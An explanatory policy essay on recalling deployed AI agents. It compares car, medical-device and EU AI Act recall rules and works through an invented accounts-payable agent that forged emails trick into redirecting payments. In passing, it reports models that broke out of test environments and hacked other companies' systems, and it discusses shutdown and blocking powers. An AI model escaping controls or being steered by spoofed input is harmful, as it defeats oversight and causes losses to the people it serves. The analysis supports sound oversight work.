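# What Recalling a Deployed AI Agent Would Require

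## What a recall is and which parts of an AI agent it must reach

A product recall is an organised effort to correct, disable or remove a product already in use. Recall rules for cars, medicines and medical devices have existed for decades and were developed for physical things, such as a car with an identification number or a pump in a hospital. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as email, databases or payment services. While it works, it can save information for later, keep a list of unfinished jobs, hold keys to other systems and change things in those systems. The agent's provider (the organisation that develops and supplies it) can replace the faulty software and still leave the saved information, unfinished jobs, keys and changes in place.

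Car recalls are a well-documented model for comparison. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the steps in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). A recall begins when the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal safety standard. The manufacturer files a report with NHTSA that identifies the vehicles, summarises the problem and describes a free remedy. It must write to the owners within 60 days of filing. If the remedy is not ready by then, it must write again once it is. It then reports its progress for eight consecutive quarters, and annually for three years after that. These reports give the number of vehicles remedied, the number that needed only an inspection, and the number the manufacturer could not reach because they had been exported, stolen or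 scrapped, or because it could not trace the owner. NHTSA uses the reports to calculate a completion rate, which is the share of recalled vehicles that have been remedied, after permitted exclusions. According to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* (2026), there were 997 recalls in 2025, covering more than 29 million vehicles.

### Three legal meanings of recall

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, a manufacturer that recalls a car can choose to repair it, replace it with an equivalent vehicle, or refund the price less depreciation. If the manufacturer chooses repair but doesn't fix the car adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the price. A repair that leaves the car with its owner is therefore a complete recall under US law, even though in everyday speech the word suggests that the product goes back to its maker.

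The repair can also be an over-the-air update, a software change sent through a network without a workshop visit. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had filed no recall papers after updating its Autopilot driver-assistance software to recognise parked emergency vehicles better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In the letter, NHTSA (2021) took the position that a manufacturer must file a recall notice when it mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if it does so through an over-the-air update.

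Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since recalled software that it had already fixed in every affected car. The software, first released on 20 August 2025, caused some cars to stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers identified the fault in October, and a corrected version reached all 3,067 affected driving systems between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on a recall on 2 December and filed its report on 10 December, 23 days after the last system received the fix. Waymo owned every car, so it had no owners to notify. The recall changed nothing in the fleet, but it produced a public account of the defect, the 12 traffic citations that resulted from it, and the remedy.

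Two recalls in November 2026 show even more clearly how the legal meaning of "recall" differs from the everyday one. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The remedy was a software update, and the taxis stayed in service (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The measures that did take the cars off certain roads were not recalls. California had barred them from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), and Waymo had then voluntarily suspended interstate driving nationwide.

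The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices reach a similar result with different vocabulary. The eCFR's *Title 21*, part of the online edition of the federal regulations, defines a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a marketed product that the FDA considers unlawful and against which it would take legal action. Correction includes repairing, modifying, adjusting or relabelling the product without moving it elsewhere. If the violation is minor or there is none, the same repair is a "market withdrawal" and not a recall.

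The FDA rules also exclude "stock recovery", meaning the removal or correction of goods that have not left the firm's direct control. This exclusion probably would not cover an agent that runs entirely on its provider's own servers, because it applies only where the firm has released no part of the lot for sale or use, and customers are using the agent. Waymo's school-bus recall suggests that car law works similarly. Waymo owned the whole fleet, so it did not need to send letters, but it still filed a recall.

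The European Union's AI Act classifies measures by what happens to the product, not by how serious the fault is, as both US laws do. Article 3(16), as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines the recall of an AI system as "any measure aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, after the system has reached deployers. Article 3(17) defines "withdrawal" as a measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The FDA's term "market withdrawal" has a different meaning. Later amendments to the article left both definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

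The European definition of a recall depends on a measure's aim, so an order to disable every copy of an agent is a recall even if some copies keep running. The definition covers systems supplied to deployers, and the Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. It also applies to an AI system, which the Act distinguishes from the general-purpose model inside it, so recalling an agent in this sense need not involve recalling its model.

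Article 3(16) does not list repair in place. If a provider discovers a dangerous fault in an agent and sends a corrected version to every installation, that update is a recall under US car law. Under the FDA's test it is a correction, and also a recall if the fault is grave enough for legal action. Under Article 3(16) it is not a recall as long as the agent keeps running, though it can instead count as one of the "corrective or preventive actions" mentioned in the Act's definition of post-market monitoring. The case is harder if the provider suspends the agent for a few hours to install the update. Article 3 sets no minimum period for disabling a system, so a short suspension could arguably count as a recall, but the wording alone does not settle the point.

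The two US laws cover cars and medical devices, so they can serve as models for an agent that does office work but impose no duties for it. The duties and powers attached to the AI Act's terms depend on other articles. In either case, the word "recall" in an announcement is poor evidence of what has happened to the product. It can mean that a provider has switched an agent off everywhere or that it patched the agent weeks ago.

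### The six parts of an agent

All three definitions centre on the product itself, though the US laws reach a little further in places. The FDA counts patient monitoring as a form of correction, and car manufacturers must have a plan for reimbursing owners who paid for the repair shortly before the recall notice. For an agent, a much larger share of the problem lies outside the software.

How much a recall must reach depends on what the agent keeps. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents that reset after each task with agents whose behaviour depends on what they stored earlier. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks is one of the latter, even if it runs for only ten minutes a day. The paper sorts what these agents accumulate into three layers: the items they carry forward, the permissions and records attached to those items,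 and the consequences they have already caused elsewhere. For a recall, it helps to add the software and separate items that need different repairs, which gives six parts: the model, its instructions and tool connections, its persistent memory, its tasks under way, its credentials, and its existing effects on other systems.

The model is the trained network that produces each decision. The instructions are the standing text that sets out the agent's job and limits. The tool connections are the code and settings that let the agent read a mailbox or order a payment. An ordinary software update changes the instructions and tool connections and may leave the other four parts unchanged.

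Persistent memory is information that the agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. Ding and colleagues distinguish between records of past events, facts, user preferences and learned procedures. Stored procedures deserve particular suspicion in a recall because the agent carries them out much as it would instructions, whereas it may weigh a wrong fact against other evidence. Updating the agent's instructions does not change these procedures, because they are stored in memory. The agent also extracts facts from old conversations and condenses them into summaries, so a false claim can remain in a summary after the original record is gone.

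Tasks under way include half-finished work and also triggers, the stored conditions under which an agent acts without a new request. A trigger that a defective version set can still fire after the corrected version has taken over.

Credentials are the keys or tokens that let an agent act in another system. A bank or email service typically checks whether a token is valid and has no reason to check which version of the agent is using it. Ding and colleagues describe tokens that remain valid after the consent that justified them has ended. They find that researchers mostly treat credentials as a configuration issue and have done little work on retiring tokens whose authority has lapsed.

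The last part consists of effects the agent has already produced in other people's systems: payments, messages, deleted files and altered records. These often can't be literally undone, because the agent does not own what it changed. A refund can offset a payment, but it is a new transaction that somebody has to agree to.

Research on these parts deals much more with retrieving stored information than with rolling it back. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they deal with, and found 269 that cover retrieval and only 27 that offer any form of rollback. They argue that this gap matters wherever an agent keeps things with consequences, such as permissions and open commitments, which seems right for an agent that handles money. They accept that it matters less for disposable information, which may be most of what agents store, because overwriting a wrong preference is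 easier than restoring an earlier state. The count covers research works, not commercial products, and they don't present their collection as exhaustive. The 27 works also include rather different mechanisms under one label.

### Who controls each part

A recall also depends on who can act on each part of the agent. A hosted agent runs on the provider's servers, while a self-hosted agent runs on machines belonging to the deployer, the organisation or person that puts the agent to work. Either kind can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, keep and copy. Open-weight models have their own column in the table because open weights change who controls the model. The table shows who can usually act on each part, though contracts and technical design can change this.

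| Part of the agent | Hosted agent | Self-hosted agent | Agent built on an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, or the company that supplies the model to it | Deployer if the model runs locally; otherwise the company that serves the model | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Instructions and tool connections | Provider, apart from the deployer's own settings | Deployer, who decides when to install the provider's new version | Whoever built the agent, and anyone who has since modified it |
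| Persistent memory | Provider holds it, often on the deployer's behalf | Deployer | Whoever runs the agent |
| Tasks under way | Provider can pause them; deployer can cancel them | Deployer | Whoever runs the agent |
| Credentials | Provider stores them; the deployer or the outside service can revoke them | Deployer stores them; the deployer or the outside service can revoke them | Whoever runs the agent stores them; the account holder or the outside service can revoke them |
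| Effects in other systems | Banks, recipients of messages and other outsiders | The same outsiders | The same outsiders |

The agents in the hosted column resemble Waymo's fleet. One company runs every unit, can see which version each one has, and can change them all without a workshop visit. The comparison holds only partly for memory and credentials, because the provider may hold the data but the customer has a say in what happens to it. It does not hold at all for the bottom row.

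The provider of a self-hosted agent can publish a corrected version and urge deployers to install it, but it cannot disable the old version unless it built in a remote switch. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because it can release a better model but cannot take back copies of the old one. The AI Act uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's, into its AI system. When such a firm builds an agent on another company's open-weight model, the firm is the more natural one to recall the agent, since the model's developer may not know that the agent exists.

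### An example: the accounts-payable agent

An invented case shows how the six parts and the different arrangements combine. A provider sells an accounts-payable agent that reads suppliers' invoices, keeps the suppliers' bank details and pays what is due. The provider has 10,000 business customers. Of these, 8,500 use the hosted agent, 1,200 run it on their own machines, and 300 bought it from resellers who kept no contact data.

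For 90 days, a defective version of the agent accepted emailed changes to suppliers' bank details without checking them. Anyone who could write a plausible email in a supplier's name could redirect payments meant for that supplier. The agent stored the false details, scheduled payments to the false accounts, paid some of the invoices and emailed suppliers about what it had done.

The check might be missing from the agent's instructions, from its tool connections or from the way the model follows its instructions, and a corrected version can add it. That version will examine the next email that asks for a change of bank details, but it may not question the details already in memory. A false account number accepted on day 40 looks the same as a genuine one unless the agent recorded where each came from. The corrected agent could therefore keep using valid credentials to pay the wrong people.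 Payments that the defective version scheduled may also go out on their due dates. Resolving the payments already made involves banks, customers and unpaid suppliers, and some of those suppliers have received emails saying that their money is on its way.

The provider can install the corrected version for the 8,500 hosted customers, 85% of the total, without their help. It must persuade the 1,200 self-hosted customers to install it themselves. It does not know who the other 300 customers, 3% of the total, are. Their share of the losses could be larger than 3%, since nobody has told them to stop using the defective version.

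## Who can order an AI agent off the market

European Union authorities can already order some AI agents off the market, but most of the rules they would enforce this way do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, no federal agency has a recall power written for AI agents. Congress is considering bills that would let the government stop the most advanced AI models, which is a different task from recalling a faulty office agent.

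### The provider's own duty

Article 20 of the AI Act places the first duty on the provider, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers recruitment, the credit scoring of individuals, education, public benefits and critical infrastructure, among other areas. A provider may conclude that an agent in an Annex III area poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, the provider must document that assessment before it puts the agent on the market, and authorities can ask to see it.

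Most agents that do office work fall outside both annexes, and acting without supervision does not by itself make an agent high-risk. The 2026 Regulation lists "Agentic AI", but only as a technology code for the bodies that assess products. But under Article 25, a deployer that starts using a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the duties under Article 20 pass to that deployer.

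The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to act immediately once it considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act, even if nobody has been harmed. The provider must bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative in the EU. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem. It must also tell the market surveillance authorities (the regulators that check products on sale) and any body that certified the system.

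US car law requires manufacturers to report for years on a recall's progress, but Article 20 has no such requirement. Article 20 also gives the provider the first choice of measure, so an authority that disagrees has to use its own powers.

Article 20 does not apply yet. It will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* and the amended Article 113 in the 2026 Regulation. Lawmakers postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Agents already on the market by those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully supplied by then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

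This grace period could discourage providers from fixing old agents by redesigning them. A redesign may bring an agent under the full set of high-risk rules, which a smaller fix avoids.

### What an authority can order

Market surveillance authorities can also order a recall under Article 79. Under the wording in RGPD's *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach of the Act, it must require the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority can set the deadline, up to a maximum in the ai-act-law.eu text of 15 working days, or less if a sectoral law sets a shorter period. "Operator" covers deployers and distributors as well as providers. This matters for self-hosted agents because the deployer is the one who can switch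 them off.

If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority must step in by banning or restricting the system on its national market, withdrawing it or recalling it (myctrl.tools, *Article 79.5*). It must also notify the Commission and the other member states.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, these powers started on 2 August 2026, 16 months before the earliest date for Article 20. Until Article 20 applies, authorities have few high-risk requirements to enforce. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, aims the procedure at high-risk systems that present a risk, prohibited systems, and systems that break the transparency rules and present a risk. An order under Article 79 in December 2026 is therefore most likely to concern a prohibited system or one that breaks the transparency rules. Since 2 December, the prohibitions have also covered AI systems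 that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The 2026 Regulation gives the European Commission's AI Office sole competence over an agent's provider when one company or corporate group has developed both the agent and its underlying model. The exceptions include critical infrastructure and products under Annex I. A general office agent from a large AI laboratory would usually fall to the AI Office, but an agent that a software firm builds on a licensed model would fall to a national authority.

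The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some others. It can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and retain data. It can also make a company's own commitments binding. A company that ignores an order for corrective action faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Before deciding on a recall, the Office must notify the authority of each national market concerned.

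The procedure can be slow to start. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is longer than the 90 days the defective version ran in the accounts-payable example.

### Recalling a general-purpose model

The Commission has a separate power over general-purpose AI models, which many different agents can run on. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A recall request need only be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments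 during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with its request. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both articles apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model would involve. The provider of a hosted model could cut off access, but that would also stop every agent that depends on it, including those that work properly. The developer of an open-weight model could do little more than stop publishing it. The 2026 Regulation allows for a similar limit in its recital on sexual images, under which corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system in question, taking into account how its provider released it, for example as open source.

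### Other EU product laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more than the AI Act for ordinary software agents, because it applies whether or not the agent's use is high-risk. It covers "products with digital elements", including software that a customer installs. Article 13 requires a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product that does not meet the cybersecurity requirements, and market surveillance authorities can order it to do so. The main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. According to the 2026 Regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the former cover the latter.

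This law applies less clearly to hosted agents. It covers remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. It probably doesn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website, even though that kind of agent would be the easiest for its provider to correct.

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers products that consumers use or are likely to use, so it is of little use for recalling an agent sold only to businesses. It defines a product as an "item", and whether that includes software sold on its own is open to dispute. In a recall, the business responsible must generally offer consumers a choice between at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement and refund.

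### The position in the United States

US car law lets NHTSA order a manufacturer to notify owners and remedy a safety defect. The FDA can order the recall of a medical device that has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. Neither power covers AI agents in general.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has come closest to removing AI from use. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face-recognition system and any algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the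 same.

These cases show that a US authority can act against a model and other things a company has built from tainted data. This is not a recall power, because the FTC must first prove or settle a case about the company's conduct. It might argue that selling a payment agent with no check on changed bank details is an unfair practice, but the case would take time, and payments could continue in the meantime.

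Congress is considering broader powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September combined a blocking power with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

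| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests models | Distinctive powers or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards, emergency halting orders, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

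The emergency orders in the SAFE AI draft are closer to a recall than approval before release, which keeps a model from reaching the market at all. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes an authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would gain this power almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

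The AI Kill Switch Act, an earlier bill, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a limit on use, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A recall law for self-hosted agents would need a similar duty, because a shutdown order achieves little if nobody has built a way to carry it out.

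### The dispute over a government power

Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen called for the government to set binding safety standards in a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. It did not explicitly ask for a recall power, but binding standards would give an authority specific requirements to enforce.

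Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accepts that the government should be able to block models, but wants a high threshold for doing so. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill the company gave to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

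Hashim (2026) replies in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The threshold would exclude most faulty agents. The accounts-payable provider has 10,000 customers, so expected losses would have to average more than $100,000 per customer to pass the financial test. The cause would also have to be on the list.

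In comments on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write perfect rules and freeze them. He prefers competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. His objection is reasonable when applied to detailed technical standards in a statute, but weaker when applied to a recall power, because a verifier that finds a dangerous agent still needs someone with the authority to stop it.

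A practical objection is that officials may not know when to use such a power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. In car law, a general test of unreasonable risk to safety is enough, but NHTSA applies it to products it has regulated for decades. An AI regulator would start with much less experience. That does not justify withholding the power, but it is a good reason to specify the evidence and rehearse the procedure.

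All sides in this dispute worry mainly about catastrophic risks from frontier models. But an agent can pay thousands of invoices to criminals even if its model is not dangerous, and a power to block only models would not address the agent's faulty instructions or tool connections.

### Memory, credentials and past actions

None of these powers expressly covers all six parts of an agent. A duty to bring a high-risk system into conformity could cover its persistent memory if the memory forms part of the system. Article 15 of the AI Act gives this reading some support, since it requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is unsettled whether an agent that stores notes without changing its model "continues to learn".

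The AI Office's power to make companies retain data could complicate repairing an agent's memory, because a provider under such an order would need to preserve the faulty records as evidence while preventing the agent from using them.

Credentials get less attention, though tokens can outlast the agent and an order against its provider does not bind the bank or email service that accepts them. EU authorities can require a business to alert users at risk, but their recall powers do not include reversing payments the agent has already made. The liability rules in the SAFE AI draft could make a developer pay for a model's unintended actions, which would compensate the victim but not necessarily correct the records or accounts the model changed.

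Article 20 would impose no duty in the case of the accounts-payable agent, even after December 2027, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use. Article 79 would be a poor fit too. Property is a fundamental right under the EU Charter, so an authority could argue that redirected payments put that right at risk, but it would also need to find a breach of the AI Act. The agent may have emailed suppliers without making clear that they were dealing with an AI. That is the most likely breach, but it is incidental, and adding the disclosure would cure it without correcting the false bank details.

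From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would offer a better way to order copies that customers install off the market, if the missing check counts as a cybersecurity failure and the product is new enough to fall under the law. That could help the 1,200 self-hosted customers and any of the 300 reseller customers who run the agent themselves. The 8,500 hosted customers would probably have to rely on their contracts and on the provider's willingness to act. US customers would be in much the same position unless the FTC brought a case.

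## Choosing between correcting, restricting and removing an agent

The provider of a faulty agent can repair it while customers keep using it, limit what it may do, or take it out of use. Medical device regulators have long experience with this choice, partly because some devices are implanted in patients and removing them requires surgery. Researchers have measured how much harm those operations cause, so doctors can weigh the risk of surgery against the risk from the defect.

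### How the FDA grades and oversees a recall

Almost all recalls of medical devices in the United States are voluntary, according to the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. A firm that corrects or removes a product because it believes the product breaks the law must notify the FDA immediately, but it can start before the agency's review. The FDA then evaluates the health hazard by considering whether the product has already harmed anyone, which groups face the greatest risk, how serious and how likely the harm is, and what the immediate and long-term consequences could be.

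This evaluation puts the recall in one of three classes. In Class I, the product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. In Class II, the harm would be temporary or medically reversible, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

A recall's class describes the hazard and does not determine the remedy, so a Class I recall can leave every device where it is. The firm proposes a recall strategy, which the FDA reviews. The strategy takes account of the hazard, how easily people can identify the product and notice the defect, how much of the product remains unused, and whether essential products would still be available. It specifies the recall's "depth", meaning whether it extends only to wholesalers, to retailers as well, or all the way to users. It also specifies whether the public needs a warning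 and how the firm will check that recipients have acted.

The eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires a firm to report a correction or removal within 10 working days of starting it if the aim is to reduce a risk to health or to remedy a violation that may present one. The firm must describe the events and the measures, list known injuries, and give the number of devices and the name of everyone it supplied. If it extends the recall to more batches, it must amend the report within 10 working days of doing so. A Class III recall needs no report, but the firm must record its reasons for not reporting and keep that record for two years beyond the device's expected life. During a recall, the FDA asks for progress reports, generally every two to four weeks, until it decides that the firm has made all reasonable efforts and can stop.

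If a firm does not voluntarily recall a dangerous device, the FDA can order it to stop distributing the device, alert health professionals and tell them to stop using it. The firm can then ask for a hearing, and the FDA may later extend the order to a full recall. It would also make sense to restrict an agent before deciding whether to remove it.

Other parts of the procedure would need changes. The eCFR's *General Provisions* define a consignee as anyone who received, purchased or used the recalled product. That would include the 300 businesses that bought the accounts-payable agent from resellers, but not the suppliers whose money went to the wrong accounts. The three classes are also based only on harm to health, so a fault that loses money would fall into Class III however large the losses. A scale for agents could still borrow the classes' distinction between reversible and irreversible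 harm, because a payment that a bank can stop is a smaller problem than one that a thief has already withdrawn.

### Corrective action under EU device law

The nearest EU equivalent to an FDA recall is the "field safety corrective action". Chen (2026), in *Field Safety Corrective Action (FSCA)*, explains that the legal definition covers any step a manufacturer takes for technical or medical reasons to prevent a serious incident with a device already on the market, or to make one less likely. This definition is based on risk, whereas an FDA recall requires a violation.

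The timing differs too. As originally adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires a manufacturer to report a corrective action before carrying it out, except in urgent cases. The national authority then assesses whether the action is adequate, using criteria that include the cause of the problem, how easily people can detect it, how likely it is to recur, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. The authority must also consider the device's clinical benefit, and therefore what patients would lose without it. The Regulation's articles on corrective action have no counterpart to the FDA's three classes.

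Manufacturers must also investigate serious incidents, and they must inform the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If an agent's provider overwrites false bank details to stop further payments, it may likewise destroy the evidence of how they got there, so it should copy the records first.

Device manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. This rule would suit agents well. An agent that misdirects one small payment per customer may not alarm any of them, but a provider with 8,500 hosted customers can see the pattern.

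### When an update counts as a recall

Software providers change their products all the time, and most changes are not recalls. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) separates the two by whether the device violates the law. A device that fails to perform as its maker represented it will generally count as violating the law, so the maker's claims help determine whether a change is a recall.

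The guidance illustrates this with a blood test that its maker represents as 95% sensitive. If sensitivity has slipped to 90%, restoring it to 95% is generally a recall. If the test still meets its specification, raising sensitivity from 95% to 98% is an enhancement. Similarly, for infusion pump software, adding larger displays that users have asked for is an enhancement, but repairing a display that fails to show drug-delivery settings as promised is a recall.

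Some updates to AI models would be just as easy to classify. Suppose the accounts-payable provider advertises that its agent catches 95% of duplicate invoices. By the FDA's reasoning, an update that restores this rate after a drop to 90% would be a recall, and one that raises it to 98% would not. But a routine update often changes many behaviours at once. It may close a security hole and make the agent better at catching duplicates but worse at reading handwritten invoices. The security repair would probably make the whole update a recall, even if the provider announces it as a better model.

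The FDA's line also gives firms a reason to promise less, because a provider can't fall short of an accuracy figure it never published. If the accounts-payable provider never told customers that the agent verified changes of bank details, it could present the missing check as a new feature. Device makers have less room to do this because they must also comply with rules on labelling and manufacturing quality. Providers of office agents face no comparable set of rules in the United States.

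The label matters because an enhancement deals only with future performance, while a recall also prompts the provider to look for damage the old version has already done, such as the false account numbers in the agent's memory. The EU's risk-based definition therefore seems the better model for agents. Under that definition, an update intended to reduce a serious risk from copies already in use would count as a recall measure, whatever the provider had promised. The FDA guidance is still useful because it treats a rise in the failure rate or a new kind of failure as a warning sign. A provider that monitors its hosted agents could check for both after every update.

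### Remedies that cause harm

Implanted defibrillators shock the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. After a series of safety advisories in 2004 and 2005, some doctors replaced the affected devices as a precaution. Gould and Krahn, in *Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (2006), surveyed 17 Canadian centres, where 533 of the 2,915 patients with affected devices had them replaced. Of those 533 patients, 43 (8.1%) had complications, 31 needed another operation, and two died after surgery to remove an infected device. The centres reported only three malfunctions related to the advisories, none of which had clinical consequences.

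Despite these figures, replacement may have been right for some patients. Doctors may have chosen the patients who had most to lose if a device failed, and follow-up averaged only 2.7 months, whereas some of the old devices might have failed years later. But replacement did not look safer with longer follow-up. Gould, Gula and colleagues followed 451 replacements at 12 institutions, probably including many of the same patients, for about a year and found complications in 9.1%. The risk also varies by centre and patient. One centre had a major complication rate of 1.24%, according to FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006), and Gould, Gula and colleagues found more complications in patients who had already had several operations at the implant site.

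Software corrections avoid surgery but carry other risks. In August 2017 the FDA approved an update for pacemakers made by Abbott, formerly St. Jude Medical, because a nearby attacker could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reproduces the agency's notice. The recall covered 465,000 implanted devices in the US, and nobody was known to have been harmed. Installation took about three minutes in a clinic, while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode.

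In the company's earlier updates, 0.161% of devices had gone back to their old software because the installation was incomplete, 0.023% had lost their settings and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have left about 750 on the old software, 107 without their settings and 14 not working at all. The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the devices and left the decision on the update to doctors and patients.

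Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* reports that only about a quarter of 10,854 patients in one later study had the pacemaker update, and 3.9% of 155 patients in a Canadian study. A patient who depends on the pacemaker could reasonably prefer a theoretical risk of hacking to a small risk of the update disabling the device, so low uptake is not necessarily a failure. The feared malfunctions were rare. Saxon, in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices*, reported that the update had left no pacemaker permanently inoperable, though Saxon also chaired Abbott's advisory board on cybersecurity.

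Abbott had much more success with an earlier patch for the home units that communicate with the implants. It sent the patch remotely and within two months had reached about 300,000 units, covering more than 80% of actively monitored patients, with no adverse events. The comparison is imperfect because this patch did not change the device that keeps the patient's heart beating. Still, it suggests that a remedy will reach far more people if it needs no appointment and poses little risk to the patient.

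A correction can also introduce new faults. A battery problem could put some Boston Scientific pacemakers into a permanent emergency mode, and doctors then had to replace them. An update in August 2025 was meant to prevent this, but it sometimes switched off a wireless connection unnecessarily when a magnet was near. The company told doctors to keep installing the update because its benefits outweighed the risks of replacing pacemakers as a precaution (Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*).

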